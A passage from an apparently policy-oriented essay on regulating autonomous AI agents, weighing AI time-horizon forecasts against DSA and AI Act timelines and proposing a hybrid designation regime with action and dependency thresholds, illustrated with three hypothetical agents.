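Doublings are also unequal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises more regularly with task length, so doublings from today's level should be more comparable with one another, at least up to the longest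 tasks in the data.

Naam (2026) raises a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares such projections with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. This is a good reason not to assume that B could run a warehouse alone for a year, but it is a weaker argument for accepting a two-year delay. Even if horizons doubled only once a year, they would quadruple in two years, while bank exposures would grow by about a tenth at their past pace.

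Most of the delay in ChatGPT's case came before the Commission's decision. In February, six months before the Commission acted, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) called the matter urgent and argued for the search-engine label.

Enforcement adds more time. According to PPC Land, the Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks from illegal products. The DSA sets no deadline for ending such a case, but it does require a designated service to assess its risks before launching a feature likely to affect them critically. If A's provider wanted to remove the approval step after designation, it would probably have to do this assessment first.

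Under the Commission's guidance, the AI Act's two-week notice would not apply to any of the three agents' models, since all are below 10^25 operations. The Commission would instead have to open a case on them under Annex XIII.

### A hybrid design

A hybrid could combine the parts that worked best, starting with a fixed threshold above which the law presumes designation. Suppose the threshold is 10 million unapproved actions a day or 1,000 organisations without a fallback. Once an agent reached a tenth of either level, its provider would have to report totals or averages for the whole quarter, every quarter. Providers would publish corrections promptly, as the Basel Committee requires of banks whose figures change after publication.

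The authority could also designate an agent below the floor, but only on grounds listed in the law, such as control of critical infrastructure or strong results in tests of unsupervised work. It would have to decide within six months, publish its reasons and renew the decision after two years. It could not on its own initiative exempt an agent above the floor. The provider could rebut the presumption, as under the Digital Markets Act, but would carry the burden of proof.

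| | Floor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved actions a day | 10 million | 2 million | 50 million | Unknown |
| Organisations without a fallback | 1,000 | 200 | 3,000 | Unknown |
| Result | | Reports only | Presumed designated | Possible designation after tests |

A would only have to report. That seems right while A asks for permission before most actions, and the DSA could still address its reach if it counts as a search engine. If another 8 million users each let A take one action a day without asking, A would reach the floor, and the next quarterly report would show the change.

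B is above both floors. Its provider might show that 48 million of its daily actions are changes to stock labels that customers can easily undo. The remaining 2 million would be below the floor for actions, but B would still be designated because 3,000 businesses could not manage without it. To show that they could, the provider would need evidence such as shutdown drills in which customers' staff took over the work.

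C is the hardest to classify. If a logistics company built an agent on C that took 12 million unapproved actions a day, the company would be the agent's provider and would have to report it. But if 10,000 small firms each ran a copy that took 5,000 actions a day, the total would be 50 million, the same as B's, and each firm would be far below both the reporting level and the floor. The authority could test C and designate it based on the results. Its developer could then improve the next version and its default settings, but could not restrict the permissions of copies already downloaded or collect logs from them.

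The hybrid has weaknesses even when the data exist. Nobody has the evidence to say whether 10 million actions is the right floor, and any fixed number will need revising as the sector grows. Providers could also change what they count as an action. If B's provider recorded every six changes to a database as one action, its count would fall from 50 million to about 8 million, below the floor, so the law would need to define an action in a way that prevents this kind of bundling.

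Separate floors also don't account for combinations. An agent with 9 million unapproved actions a day and 900 dependent organisations would escape the presumption, although it might be more dangerous than one with 11 million actions and no dependent organisations. A score would handle that case better. The authority could instead choose to designate such an agent, but only if the listed grounds covered it.

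The process would not be very fast either. If providers reported a month after each quarter, the authority took two months to confirm the designation and providers then had four months to comply, the first duties would start seven months after the quarter ended. At METR's pace, that is almost two doublings. Simple duties such as payment limits could start sooner, but a provider would need much of that time to arrange audits and shutdown drills with thousands of customers.
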